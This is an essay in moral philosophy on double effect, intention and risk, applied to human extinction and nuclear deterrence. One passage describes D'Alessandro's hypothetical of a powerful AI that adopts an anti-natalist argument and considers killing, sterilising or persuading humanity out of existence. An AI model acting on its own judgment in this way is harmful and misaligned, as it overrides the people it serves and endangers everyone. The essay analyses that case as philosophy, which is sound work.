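| An act is intentional under a description if... | The terror bomber's defence |
|---|---|
| the agent intends his act to fit that description | He did not care whether the people he killed were innocent |
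| the act must fit that description for his plan to be fully realised | The plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been an enemy combatant |
| the fact that the act fits that description is part of his reason for doing it | He would have had the same reason to bomb a city full of combatants |

The terror bomber is the standard example of someone who violates the doctrine, so he cannot be excused because he did not aim at his victims' innocence. Huemer expects defenders of double effect to reply that the bomber violates it by intentionally harming people he had good reason to believe were innocent. But such reasons can be stronger or weaker, so defenders must then say how probable the victims' innocence has to be.

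*Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a similar case that makes the defence look even worse, in which someone sets out to shoot the first mammal he sees at the zoo. If the first mammal happens to be a visitor, he could say that he was only after a mammal and that the victim's being human played no part in his plan, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

A simpler response is to forbid the intentional killing of any human being, innocent or not. The skier's state of mind would no longer matter. Tenenbaum uses such a ban to keep his examples simple, but he calls it extreme and implausible even by absolutist standards. The ban would still not remove every doubt about the victim, since an agent can be unsure whether his target is a human being.

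### Innocence when everyone is at risk

Exterminating humanity means killing every infant, so the probability that innocent people are among the dead is 1. A terror bomber could argue that a city might conceivably contain only enemy combatants, though this is extremely improbable. Someone who set out to exterminate humanity could not use this defence, because the human race could not consist only of combatants.

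Huemer's objection therefore barely weakens premise 1 in the case the argument is about. People can still dispute whether the killing is intended. Wicker, for example, argues that using a nuclear bomb, properly described, involves intentionally killing innocent people along with combatants, and that the deaths of the innocent are not a side effect.

An absolutist who prohibits only intended killing may avoid the problem of risk when he runs an extinction risk and still face it when he tries to prevent extinction. Suppose a government's agents are 90% sure that a biologist is about to release a virus that would kill everyone, and they can stop him only by shooting him dead. There is a 10% chance that he is a harmless man working on a vaccine. The agents would intend to kill him, so a ban that tolerates no risk of intentionally killing an innocent person forbids the shot, even with eight billion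 lives at stake. If the absolutist allows some risk of killing an innocent man, he needs a threshold for how much.

### Tenenbaum's alternative

Tenenbaum tries to keep absolute rules without relying on double effect. He starts with a truck driver who has to get from Farawayland to Nowheresville. The towns are a few miles apart, but the journey by road takes days. The driver could get there quickly by cutting across farmland, but local children often run about there, and the truck is too high for him to see them.

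If the driver only wants to sell his wheat, he may not take the short cut across the fields. He still may not in July, when the children are on holiday and more of them are likely to be in the fields, and Tenenbaum thinks this is true even if he is carrying food to famine victims. In September the farmers keep children out for the harvest, and the rule is strictly enforced. The driver carrying food to famine victims must then take the short cut, and a worse famine would not weaken that requirement.

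Tenenbaum argues against explaining these verdicts with what he calls the multiplicative model, which multiplies the probability of hitting a child by the wrongness of doing so and compares the result with the expected good. He accepts that probability can decide whether an act is permissible, and that a higher risk to the children could never help the driver's case, but he denies that wrongness must therefore vary smoothly with risk. Suppose a man may not shoot at his attacker because he would seriously endanger a bystander who is running towards the line of fire. If he aims a millimetre to the east, he will still hit the attacker and will very slightly reduce the danger to the bystander. That surely can't make the shot permissible, yet on a model with an exact break-even point, some tiny change of this sort must do so.

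Tenenbaum holds that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that what an agent knows partly determines which acts he can perform. Suppose a man remembers promising to do something for his wife but not what it was, and his best guess is buying yogurt. On the multiplicative model, he can buy the yogurt and thereby keep his promise with some probability. On Tenenbaum's view, he can no longer keep the promise intentionally, and buying yogurt in case that was what he promised is a different act.

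He treats killing and endangering in the same way, and gives these rules as an illustration:

1. One ought not to kill.
2. One may not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
3. One may impose trivial risks on others to secure small goods.

The second rule might permit a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, but not to get an apology from a rude driver. Tenenbaum doubts that "endangering" is just a name for a range of probabilities. He is a poor driver and a terrible shot, so a passenger in his car may be more likely to die than a man at whom he fires a few bullets from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering someone, even if he drives and shoots for the same reason, to make his baby laugh. This is a fair point about how people classify acts, although the passenger might reasonably care more about the probability of dying.

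The theory also offers an answer to the question about innocence. Suppose one may kill a culpable aggressor in self-defence, and all other killing is absolutely wrong. For Tenenbaum, the permission applies only if the agent *knows* that his target is a culpable aggressor. If he isn't sure whether the person next to a terrorist is her bodyguard or a passer-by, he has to find out before he shoots. The permission doesn't depend on a numerical threshold, so two killings that are each permissible can't together exceed such a threshold.

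A related difficulty remains, because a soldier may know each time he shoots that his target is an aggressor, and also know that over a long war he will probably make a mistake. Tenenbaum answers that a series of acts can be a further act with its own moral status. In his example, an office worker occasionally takes his dog in the lift, although some unknown colleague has a dangerous allergy. The colleague would be harmed only if the lift broke down with him and the dog inside, so each trip is permissible. Then the office worker becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day. If the colleague falls ill, the operator can no longer call it a tragic coincidence or excuse himself on the grounds that he thought about only one trip at a time.

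Tenenbaum's view handles extinction better than Tarsney's rule that a combination of choices is permissible if each choice is. A board that approves a dangerous programme in a hundred small steps is also carrying out the whole programme, and must justify that too. Tenenbaum gives no precise test for when a series of acts is wrong although each act is permissible. He says that firing many mostly empty guns at someone is no better than taking the same total risk with one gun, whereas setting up a court system is a different act from conducting a trial.

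Someone who runs a 1% risk of extinction does not know that anyone will die, so on this theory he is endangering people rather than killing them. One of Tenenbaum's examples suggests that he would find it difficult to call even a much smaller risk trivial. A man charges children $20 to pet his llama, which he knows does not spit. He then learns that one girl has an allergy, and that llama saliva would leave her in lifelong agony. Tenenbaum thinks that with so much at stake the man may no longer count as knowing that the llama won't spit, in which case he would be endangering her for profit. With everyone's life at stake, very few people could claim to know that a risky project was safe. Anyone else would need a very significant good to justify the project, which is close to what the proportionality condition requires.

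The theory still conflicts with premise 1. Tenenbaum notes that a person who knowingly kills breaks the rule against killing even if he merely foresees the death. If a government knew that its project would end humanity, the project would be absolutely wrong, even if no one wanted that result.

The theory's main drawback is its vagueness. Lee-Stronach complains that informal standards, such as "reasonable" or "acceptable" risk, are often disguised tautologies. "Endangering" has slightly more content, but it won't help a regulator decide whether a 0.1% risk of extinction is tolerable and a 1% risk is not.

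### Hunters, druggists and embryos

Catholic moral theology had rules about doubt long before this debate. Tauer (1984), in *The Tradition of Probabilism and the Moral Status of the Early Embryo*, explains that theologians distinguish a doubt of law, about whether a rule exists or how far it extends, from a doubt of fact, about whether a particular act complies with the rule. Many theologians allowed people considerable freedom when the law was in doubt. Under the system called probabilism, a person could follow a well-supported opinion in favour of liberty even if the opposite opinion was more probable. In 1690, Pope Alexander VIII condemned the other extreme, rigorism, which forbade people to act on even the most probable opinion in favour of liberty.

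When a doubt about the facts endangers someone's life, however, the theologians require the safer course. Their usual example is a hunter who must not shoot at movement in the bushes because he cannot tell whether it comes from an animal or a man.

The Church reasons about embryos in a similar way. The Vatican's 1974 declaration on abortion leaves open when an embryo receives a soul, but calls it a grave sin "to dare to risk murder". (Tauer argues that this misapplies the traditional rules.) In *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), Pope John Paul II writes that "the mere probability that a human person is involved" would be enough to justify an absolute ban on interventions aimed at killing an embryo. This seems to rule out intended killing whenever there is any risk that the victim is a person.

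The tradition probably does not apply zero tolerance everywhere. In another of Tauer's examples, a druggist who has reason to think that one of several similar bottles contains poison may not dispense from any of them. A druggist with no such reason cannot be absolutely certain about his bottles either, but presumably he may go on serving customers. Similarly, John Paul II allows the state to execute an offender in very rare cases of absolute necessity, although no court can rule out a mistake.

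He treats side effects differently. A doctor may give a dying patient painkillers that might shorten his life, because death is "not willed or sought" and there are reasonable motives for running the risk. Doctors may also carry out a procedure intended to heal an embryo if it does not involve "disproportionate risks". So, as premise 1 predicts, even a small probability that the embryo is a person rules out killing it on purpose, while a larger probability of killing it by accident may be acceptable if the treatment is valuable enough.

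The druggist fits the pattern less neatly, because the theologians forbid him to risk poisoning a customer even though the death would be a side effect of trying to cure people. Even the hunter is an awkward example of intended killing, since he wants to shoot an animal and shooting a man would not help him do that. Tauer quotes the moralist Henry Davis, who held that everyone has a right that others not risk injuring or killing him, but if that right were absolute, it would rule out driving.

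The best explanation is probably that neither man has a good enough reason to take the risk. The hunter can wait, and the druggist can test the bottles. If so, the theologians are applying something like the proportionality condition and the minimisation requirement. They might then judge the druggist differently if a patient were dying and only one bottle in a thousand were suspect. If they instead meant that the safer course is compulsory whatever the stakes, premise 1 is too narrow even for the tradition that produced double effect.

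### What proportionality has to do instead

If the prohibition covers only intended killing, it needs no risk threshold for someone who clearly does not intend anyone's death. But it then exempts that person however large the risk is, whether the chance of extinction is one in a billion or 90%. Only the proportionality condition and the minimisation requirement can distinguish between those two cases.

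The problem of repeated risks could also return. If an absolutist weighs the total risk against the total good, two projects that are acceptable separately can also be acceptable together, as long as their benefits add up in the same way as their risks. But if he also holds that no good could be proportionate to an extinction risk above a certain size, he reintroduces a threshold and all its difficulties.

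Barrington's example suggests that a ban limited to intended killing is too permissive. A gunman fires at a woman with a gun that has one empty chamber in a hundred. Killing her would ruin his plan to save many others, so he does not intend her death, and the ban does not cover him. An absolutist who thinks he would be murdering her could say that he uses the danger to her as his means, or that some unintended killings are murder. Either answer would make it harder to exempt people who risk causing extinction.

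## Intending extinction, intending a risk and accepting a risk

Barrington's gunman does not intend to kill the woman, but whether he intends to endanger her depends on how pulling the trigger saves people. Suppose a kidnapper has promised to release his hostages if the gunman plays Russian roulette with her life. The plan then works because she is in danger. Suppose instead that the click of the hammer on an empty chamber disarms a bomb. The danger then does not help his plan, and he would much prefer an unloaded gun.

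People who put all of humanity at risk can differ in the same way. Premise 2 of the argument from double effect is only that they do not intend extinction. They might still intend the risk of it.

### Four states of mind

An agent may want humanity to die out, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. He may find the risk of extinction useful without wanting extinction itself. Or he may accept the risk because it comes with something he wants.

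| State of mind | Example | Would the plan fail if everyone survived? | Would the plan fail if there were no danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming at extinction as an end | A man releases a virus because he hates humanity and wants it gone | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing extinction as a means | A man releases the same virus so that wild animals can have the planet to themselves | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a risk of extinction as a means | A government switches on an unreliable doomsday machine so that its rivals, fearing for all humanity, will give way | No | Yes |
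| Accepting a risk of extinction as a side effect | A laboratory modifies a virus to develop a vaccine, knowing that the virus might escape | No | No |

An agent's intention also affects what he does when things don't go as expected. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares the driver of a runaway tram, who steers towards one man to avoid hitting five, with a judge who can stop a riot only by having an innocent man executed. If the man on the track clings to the side of the tunnel and survives, the driver "does not then leap off and brain him with a crowbar", whereas the judge has to find another way to kill his victim if the hanging fails. Similarly, the man who hates humanity will try again if his virus dies out, but the laboratory's staff will be relieved if their virus never escapes.

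Accepting a risk is by far the most common of the four. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* gives the example of selling a life-saving medicine that will cause a few fatal allergic reactions, which is much like running a vaccination campaign.

### Who could want extinction

Foot also describes merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew was poisonous. She compares them with imaginary gravediggers who sell the same oil to create orders for graves. Unlike the merchants, the gravediggers need people to die. Extinction could have no counterpart to the gravediggers, because both they and the families who were going to pay them would be dead.

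Almost anyone who might use extinction as a means faces the same difficulty. Any good that resulted from the deaths of all human beings would come after no human being was left to enjoy it. By contrast, a terror bomber's country can benefit from a massacre, but only because the country survives. The few possible exceptions include a believer who expects the end of the world to bring the saved to paradise.

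An agent could also value the absence of people. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until they remove humanity. Anti-natalists, who think it wrong to have children, offer a reason that concerns human beings themselves. The best-known of them, David Benatar, argues that most lives are very bad, and that nobody is wronged by not being born. D'Alessandro gives a version that does not need such a gloomy view of life:

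1. Creating a person causes that person both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming someone, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting someone.
3. Harming is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. The expected benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.

Therefore, procreation is wrong. Many people would reject step 3 once they saw that it led to this conclusion. But someone who accepts the argument can regard extinction as a means to a good for human beings, because preventing suffering does not require anyone to exist afterwards.

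Such a person need not favour killing anybody. D'Alessandro imagines a powerful AI system that accepts the argument and expects people to use it to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds. If its overriding aim is to commit as few wrongs as possible in the long run, it might kill or disable the roughly 10<sup>10</sup> people now alive to avoid helping to create 10<sup>23</sup> or more. If it refuses to commit any wrong along the way, it might instead persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should stop reproducing, or sterilise everyone if it thought this was permissible.

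If the system killed everyone, it would intend their deaths as a means, or at least something very close to that. But if it sterilised people or persuaded them not to have children, it would intend humanity to die out without intending any particular person to die. An absolute prohibition on intended killing would cover neither plan. An absolutist could condemn forced sterilisation as a grave assault, but would need a different objection to persuasion. D'Alessandro suggests that extinction by persuasion would still be a tragedy, much as a suicide under heavy social pressure is.

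Very few of the people who endanger humanity therefore violate the intention condition. Misanthropes, zealots who want the planet for wild animals, and anti-natalists who are prepared to kill do violate it, and some people who would welcome humanity's replacement by AI may too. Ordinary governments, laboratories and companies do not, because their members would lose everything they care about if humanity went extinct.

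The condition that the harm not be intended is much less useful for judging extinction risks than it is in war. Governments have adopted terror bombing because killing some people can benefit others. Hardly any institution has a motive for killing everybody, so the lack of such an intention counts little in an institution's favour. Foot's merchants did not intend to kill anyone either, and she says both morality and the law would count them as murderers.

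### When the danger itself is useful

Defenders of double effect often say that someone who attempts a risky rescue foresees the risk but does not intend it. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke gives the example of a parent who throws a child out of a burning building. The good and bad effects cannot both occur, since the child will either survive the fall or die from it. On Uniacke's account, the parent intends to save the child and merely foresees that the fall may kill the child.

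Alison McIntyre replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this confuses intending to cause death with intending to impose a risk of death. The parent does not intend the child to die, but chooses the window because the fall is less likely to kill the child than the fire is. A surgeon chooses a dangerous operation for the same kind of reason. McIntyre concludes that both the parent and the surgeon intend to impose the lower risk, because imposing it is their means of rescue.

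This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The parent would welcome a pile of mattresses under the window. The plan requires the child to leave the building, but the danger of the fall doesn't help it succeed. A low risk is attractive only because it is less dangerous than a high one. McIntyre is right that the parent intends the throw and the fall, and can't deny this by saying that the aim was only to rescue the child. But that doesn't mean the parent intends the fall to be dangerous.

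The disagreement matters whenever someone runs one extinction risk to avoid a larger one. Suppose a space agency fires an untested device at an approaching asteroid, knowing the device might make the impact worse. On McIntyre's view, the agency intends to impose a risk of extinction. If the mattress test is right, the agency merely accepts that risk, because a perfectly safe device would have served its purpose better.

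Some plans do depend on creating a danger. The strategist Thomas Schelling considered how a country could coerce another with nuclear weapons when nobody would believe it would deliberately start a suicidal war. His answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". In a passage from *The Strategy of Conflict* quoted in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, he describes "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", which the threatening side does not completely control. The other side backs down because it fears that events will get out of control.

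A government that does this wants the danger but not a war, which would ruin its plan. It needs the danger because nobody would back down from a crisis they knew was safe. It therefore intends the risk, whether or not it also intends to retaliate if attacked.

The intended risk may still not be a risk of *extinction*. If a rival government backs down only because it fears for its own cities, and not because of the danger to people in Bolivia or New Zealand, the threatening government uses a risk of war as its means and accepts the risk of extinction as a side effect. It would use the risk of extinction as a means only if it relied on its rival's fear that everyone might die, as the owner of the doomsday machine does.

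### Whether intending a risk is like intending a death

Someone can commit murder by exposing a person to even a tiny risk. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, compares two people who each ask a wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows. Each knows that the uncle has a one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning, and in each case he is struck and killed. One ignored the risk because it seemed negligible, while the other hoped to inherit the uncle's fortune and sent him out to expose him to the lightning.

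McMahan thinks the doctrine should imply that the heir's act is specially objectionable, although it need not imply that the heir is a murderer. But the heir wants the risk only because he wants the death, so the example doesn't show that intending a risk while hoping that nobody will die is as bad as intending a death.

A circus knife-thrower is a better test. The audience pays to see somebody in danger, so the act would fail with rubber knives. He uses the danger to his assistant as a means of entertaining them, but he does not intend her death. If she has agreed, few people would compare him to a murderer. If he ties a stranger to the board against her will, he wrongs her even if every knife misses, though he still hasn't tried to kill her.

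McMahan treats exposure to a risk of harm as bad in itself, which helps explain the stranger's complaint. The knife-thrower intends something bad for her, but it is not as bad as death. McMahan's revised doctrine also covers an agent who intends to affect someone in a way he believes is sufficient for a significant harm, or for a *high* probability of one. McMahan regards this as morally equivalent to intending the harm, because the agent knows he cannot do one without the other.

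That seems right for the gunman with ninety-nine loaded chambers, who could hardly defend himself by pointing to the empty one. But someone must then say how high a probability counts as high, which brings back a version of the risk threshold. The difficulty is less serious here because McMahan proposes only a stronger presumption against such acts, not an absolute ban. He also allows the victim's consent to cancel the presumption, as the circus assistant's consent does.

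Another reason to treat an intended risk as worse than an accepted one is that an agent who intends a risk can't fully comply with the minimisation requirement. The laboratory can add filters and airlocks until the virus has almost no chance of escaping, and its vaccine will be just as good. But the owner of the doomsday machine can't make it safe without losing his hold over his rivals, so he has a continuing reason to preserve some of the danger, and perhaps to increase it when his rivals grow used to it.

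Intending an extinction risk should require a stronger justification than accepting a risk of the same size. It doesn't follow that an absolute prohibition on intended killing applies, at least when extinction is far from certain and any death would ruin the agent's plan.

### The problem of closeness

Asking whether a plan would fail without the harm is a useful test, but an ingenious defendant can often pass it. In a story that Foot retells, a fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as floodwater rises. The explorers have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they don't want to kill the man, only "to blow him into small pieces" and clear the exit. Foot thinks this is ridiculous, but she admits it is hard to say how close a harm must be to the agent's aim before it counts as part of that aim.

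The terror bomber can argue the same way. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, report an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that the bomber only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have succeeded. McMahan observes that hardly any plan strictly requires a person to die, so a doctrine that counted only what is strictly required as intended would condemn very little.

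Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, also finds a problem in the wording of the test. Suppose each bomber is asked whether he would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. If each changes only that belief, the terror bomber would still expect his raid to lower morale, so both would answer no. If each also changes any other beliefs that his view of cause and effect requires him to change, the tactical bomber would have to imagine the factory surviving, because he thinks he cannot destroy it without killing civilians, and both would answer yes.

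The test needs something in between, and a natural choice is to remove the deaths and whatever results from them but leave the raid's other effects in place. The tactical bomber then still destroys the factory, while the terror bomber no longer frightens anyone. This distinguishes the two men, but the terror bomber can still say that he only needed people to appear dead.

Philosophers have proposed many criteria of closeness, and none has won general acceptance. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed them in 2015 in a paper whose subtitle says the solutions "fall short". *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection is a dilemma that remains unsolved. Some defenders of the doctrine still think they can answer the objection, including Stuchlik (2021) in *The Closeness Problem*.

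For extinction, the problem mostly concerns people who already intend something drastic. The zealot could say that he only needs people to stop occupying the land, but this is no better than the explorers' excuse. The owner of the doomsday machine has a more interesting defence, since he only needs his rivals to *believe* in the danger. If he secretly disconnected the machine and they never found out, he would get what he wanted without endangering anyone. But if he leaves it connected because he expects their spies to detect a bluff, he has chosen real danger as his means of convincing them.

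A similar reply can be made about the terror bomber, who intends to kill the civilians as a way of making them look dead. McMahan warns that, by the same reasoning, someone who can stop an attacker only with a flamethrower intends to kill him as a way of incapacitating him, which followers of Aquinas deny.

The laboratory's case is much easier. The laboratory doesn't intend any effect on the people it endangers, so there is no such effect that their deaths could be close to.

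### Direct and indirect agency

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to do without a criterion of closeness. He calls agency *direct* when the agent deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and this harms them. Agency is *indirect* when the agent intends nothing of that kind for the victims, or when what he intends for them does not contribute to their harm. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he intends his bombs to hit the civilians, even if he does not strictly intend their deaths. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because it treats the victims as available for the agent's purposes.

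Quinn's definition also covers some behaviour that looks harmless. Fischer and colleagues imagine that Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam listening, so he makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear the music and dies in a collision with a drunk driver. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in his plan, and Sam has died as a result, but nobody would put Jack in the same class as the terror bomber. If Quinn replies that the death must come from the same aspect of Sam's involvement that helped Jack, the problem of closeness returns, because only the *appearance* of death helped the terror bomber and the definition again fails to cover him.

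McMahan's revision avoids this result because it depends on what the agent believes. Jack does not believe that sending Sam to a coffeehouse is likely to kill him, while the terror bomber knows that bombing people is likely to kill them.

The choice between these versions affects which extinction risks count as the more serious kind. Suppose a government adds a new drug to the world's drinking water to prevent a disease, knowing that the drug has a small chance of killing everyone. The government does not intend any deaths or danger, but it deliberately involves everybody, and its plan works only because they drink the water. If the drug killed them, this would be direct agency under Quinn's definition but indirect under McMahan's, because the government did not believe that drinking the water carried a high probability of harm. A laboratory that let a virus escape would be an indirect agent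 under both definitions.

### Judging what other people intend

Outsiders usually have to infer what a government or a company intends, and their moral views may influence the inference. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave short stories to people in a Manhattan park. In one story, a company chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and starts the programme, which does harm it. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In a second experiment, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill gives an order that moves soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it.

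In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe later repeated the chairman story but asked some participants whether harming or helping the environment was the chairman's *intention*.

| Question | Participants | Yes, in the harm story | Yes, in the help story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chairman do it intentionally? | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Did the lieutenant do it intentionally? | 42 | 77% | 30% |
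| Did the chairman do it intentionally? (follow-up) | 63, shared with the next row | 87% | 20% |
| Was it the chairman's intention? (follow-up) | 63, shared with the row above | 29% | 0% |

In the two original experiments, participants gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harm stories, but only 1.4 out of 6 for praise in the help stories. Those who gave more praise or blame were more likely to say he had acted intentionally.

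Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler report in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that researchers have replicated the effect with other stories, languages and populations. Some philosophers suspect that people call the harm intentional only because denying it would sound like an excuse. To test this, Sytsma and colleagues asked 67 participants to rank four statements about the chairman. About 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and only 21% chose the one that he was to blame but had not harmed it intentionally, which suggests that most people mean it when they call the harm intentional.

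These results are awkward for the doctrine of double effect, which is supposed to use the difference between intended and foreseen harm to reach a moral verdict. If people first decide that an act is wrong and then call its side effects intentional, the reasoning is circular. The results also make it harder to accept Chappell's suggestion that a shared understanding of actions settles what someone does intentionally, since that understanding may already include a moral verdict.

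The follow-up reduces the difficulty. The doctrine concerns what an agent intends, and most participants did not think harming the environment was the chairman's intention. But 29% did, even though he had said he only wanted profit. When a critic says a company is intentionally endangering humanity and a supporter denies it, they may agree entirely about what the company's plan is and disagree only about whether the project is worth the danger.

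A better test of intention is whether the plan needs the harm in order to succeed. The chairman's programme would have made just as much money if it had not harmed the environment, so he did not intend the harm. He is still to blame, because he showed no interest in finding a cleaner way to make the same profit.

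## Nuclear deterrence as an earlier test

A state that practises nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked, hoping to prevent an attack. During the Cold War, philosophers and theologians argued at length about whether such a threat could be morally right. Although a full-scale war might have ended humanity, most of the debate was about the intention to kill the people of particular cities.

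That intention is conditional, meaning the agent intends to do something if a certain condition holds. A government that will destroy Moscow if Moscow attacks has a conditional intention to kill millions of people, but hopes never to act on it.

### The Deontologist's Argument

McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out what he takes to be the most familiar moral objection to deterrence. He calls it the Deontologist's Argument, after the view that some acts are wrong apart from their results. It makes three claims:

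1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a government must threaten in order to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. Any credible policy of deterrence involves a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.

Therefore, deterrence is wrong, even if it works and nobody ever fires a missile.

Claim 1 relies on two rules of just war theory, which forbid intentionally killing noncombatants and causing more harm than the good achieved can justify. An attack on a city breaks the first rule, and most other nuclear attacks would break the second. McMahan accepts that a small strike on a remote military base might break neither, but he thinks threats of limited strikes deter mainly because the strikes might escalate.

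For claim 2, the natural-law philosopher Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, gives the example of a terrorist who will set off a bomb if his demands are not met. The terrorist hopes to get what he wants without killing anyone, but Grisez considers him morally a murderer. The condition limits when he will kill but does not make him less willing to do it.

Some defenders of deterrence rejected claim 3, suggesting that a president might be bluffing or undecided. McMahan answers that the president cannot fire the missiles alone. A government has to select and train crews who will fire on command, so at least the crews must have the intention. And an enemy would soon discover a bluff that involved everybody.

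### McMahan's objections

McMahan opposes deterrence but thinks this is a bad argument against it. He asks whether claim 2 allows exceptions. If it does, a defender of deterrence can call the intention a lesser evil, and the dispute becomes one about consequences. If it doesn't, McMahan argues, deterring a war is as wrong as waging one because nothing could excuse either, a conclusion he finds absurd.

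An absolutist can resist the second half of this dilemma. Two prohibitions may both be absolute but differ in seriousness, and McMahan grants that an absolutist can think it more evil to murder a hundred people than one. McMahan's point about what his opponents recommend is stronger. Barrie Paskins, who thought deterrence immoral, proposed deep cuts in the arsenal instead of immediate disarmament, comparing deterrence to an affair with a mistress who might kill herself if her lover left abruptly. But nobody would advise a government that was burning cities to stop gradually.

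McMahan also offers two counterexamples. In the first, Sinceria and Incertia both face a hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have read the Deontologist's Argument, so they avoid deciding whether to retaliate. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack. Suppose that Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 5% chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then two and a half times as likely to use its weapons, yet by the argument only Sinceria acts wrongly.

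A follower of double effect could reply that Incertia must still meet the proportionality condition, and may well fail to. But the doctrine would still absolutely forbid Sinceria to adopt the safer policy.

In the second counterexample, a head of state has sole control over the weapons and knows he would never use them. His bluff would protect millions of people at no risk to anyone else. But his officers, who believe him, would have the forbidden intention, so the argument rules out the policy. McMahan thinks the leader would have a duty to adopt the policy.

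Some writers had defended claim 2 by saying that murderous intentions corrupt the people who have them. McMahan finds it bizarre to treat the people running the policy as its victims. He criticizes J. E. Hare and Carey Joynt for weighing the mental health of the crews who bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki against the general welfare without mentioning the dead. He thinks the primary victims of deterrence are the people who would suffer if it failed.

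He therefore replaces claim 2 with the principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that carries such a risk. For example, a man with a violent temper who buys a gun risks killing someone, even if he has no plan to. The new principle treats Sinceria and Incertia alike and permits the solitary bluff. But it is not absolute, so the size of the risk matters, and a terrible enough alternative could justify taking it.

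### Kavka's paradox

The philosopher Gregory Kavka had already attacked claim 2, which he called the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a "Special Deterrent Situation", in which four things are true:

- The agent probably has to form a real intention to harm innocent people in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack, because the enemy would see through a bluff.
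- The intention is very likely to prevent the attack.
- The stakes are enormous, and the expected benefits of having the intention clearly exceed the costs.
- If the attack came anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

In Kavka's example, a nation that has just been destroyed could retaliate only by killing millions of innocent people, and the fallout and dust might cause human extinction. The paradox is that retaliating would be wrong, but forming the intention in advance seems right because it would probably prevent both the attack and the retaliation.

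Kavka explains that an intention can have effects even if nobody carries it out. Usually the main effect of intending to kill someone is that he dies. A deterrent intention changes what the enemy does, and if it succeeds, the occasion for killing never comes. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka makes the same point with an offer of a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there would be no reason to drink the toxin, which causes a day of severe sickness.

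A rational and good person would have trouble forming either intention, because he would know he had conclusive reasons not to carry it out. Kavka accepts the odd result that such a person might have a duty to corrupt himself.

Kavka distinguishes *deliberately risking killing*, as when someone speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, from *risking deliberately killing*, as when a mild-mannered youth joins a violent gang. A government that trains itself to retaliate also risks deliberately killing. Kavka thinks that an absolutist who forbids only acts of killing can permit a government to run a small risk of committing one. Grisez could not accept this, because he holds that being willing to kill is already wrong.

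Another opponent, Gerald Dworkin, imagined two machines for defending a country. One can return half of the incoming missiles, but only to their launch sites. The other can send them anywhere, and its owner aims it at enemy cities. If the launch sites are near cities, both machines may kill the same number of civilians. Dworkin permits only the first machine, because its owner does not use the danger to civilians as a means of deterrence. If the enemy moved its launch sites to a desert, the first machine's owner would not redirect the missiles to keep civilians in danger.

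Kavka replies that this shows who has the better values, not who acts permissibly. He compares the owner of the second machine to a man who throws dynamite out of a window to save himself, although it might injure people below. The comparison doesn't help Kavka much, because the man with the dynamite would be delighted to find the street empty, which makes him more like the owner of the *first* machine.

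### The bishops and their critics

In their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*, the Catholic bishops of the United States condemned almost every use of nuclear weapons. They also held that a deterrence strategy must not involve any intention to use them indiscriminately or disproportionately. Yet they gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They seemed to accept all three claims of the Deontologist's Argument but reject its conclusion.

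In *Nuclear Deterrence*, McGray (1985) lists the constraints that came with their acceptance. The government must not target civilian populations, plan to fight and win a nuclear war, or seek nuclear superiority, and it must treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

McGray tries to make the bishops consistent by giving up claim 3. A government can keep its weapons without deciding to use them immorally, and its enemy will still be afraid that it might. The remaining danger is that somebody fires them by accident, by mistake or under pressure. McGray calls this a "proximate occasion" of sin, meaning a situation likely to lead someone into sin, and argues that double effect can justify staying in it for a while. On his account, the doctrine's conditions are met because maintaining the deterrent is not wrong in itself, the government intends only to prevent an attack, the danger of firing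 is not the means of preventing it, and disarming unilaterally would also be dangerous. He admits that the last condition is the most doubtful, because nobody knows the probabilities.

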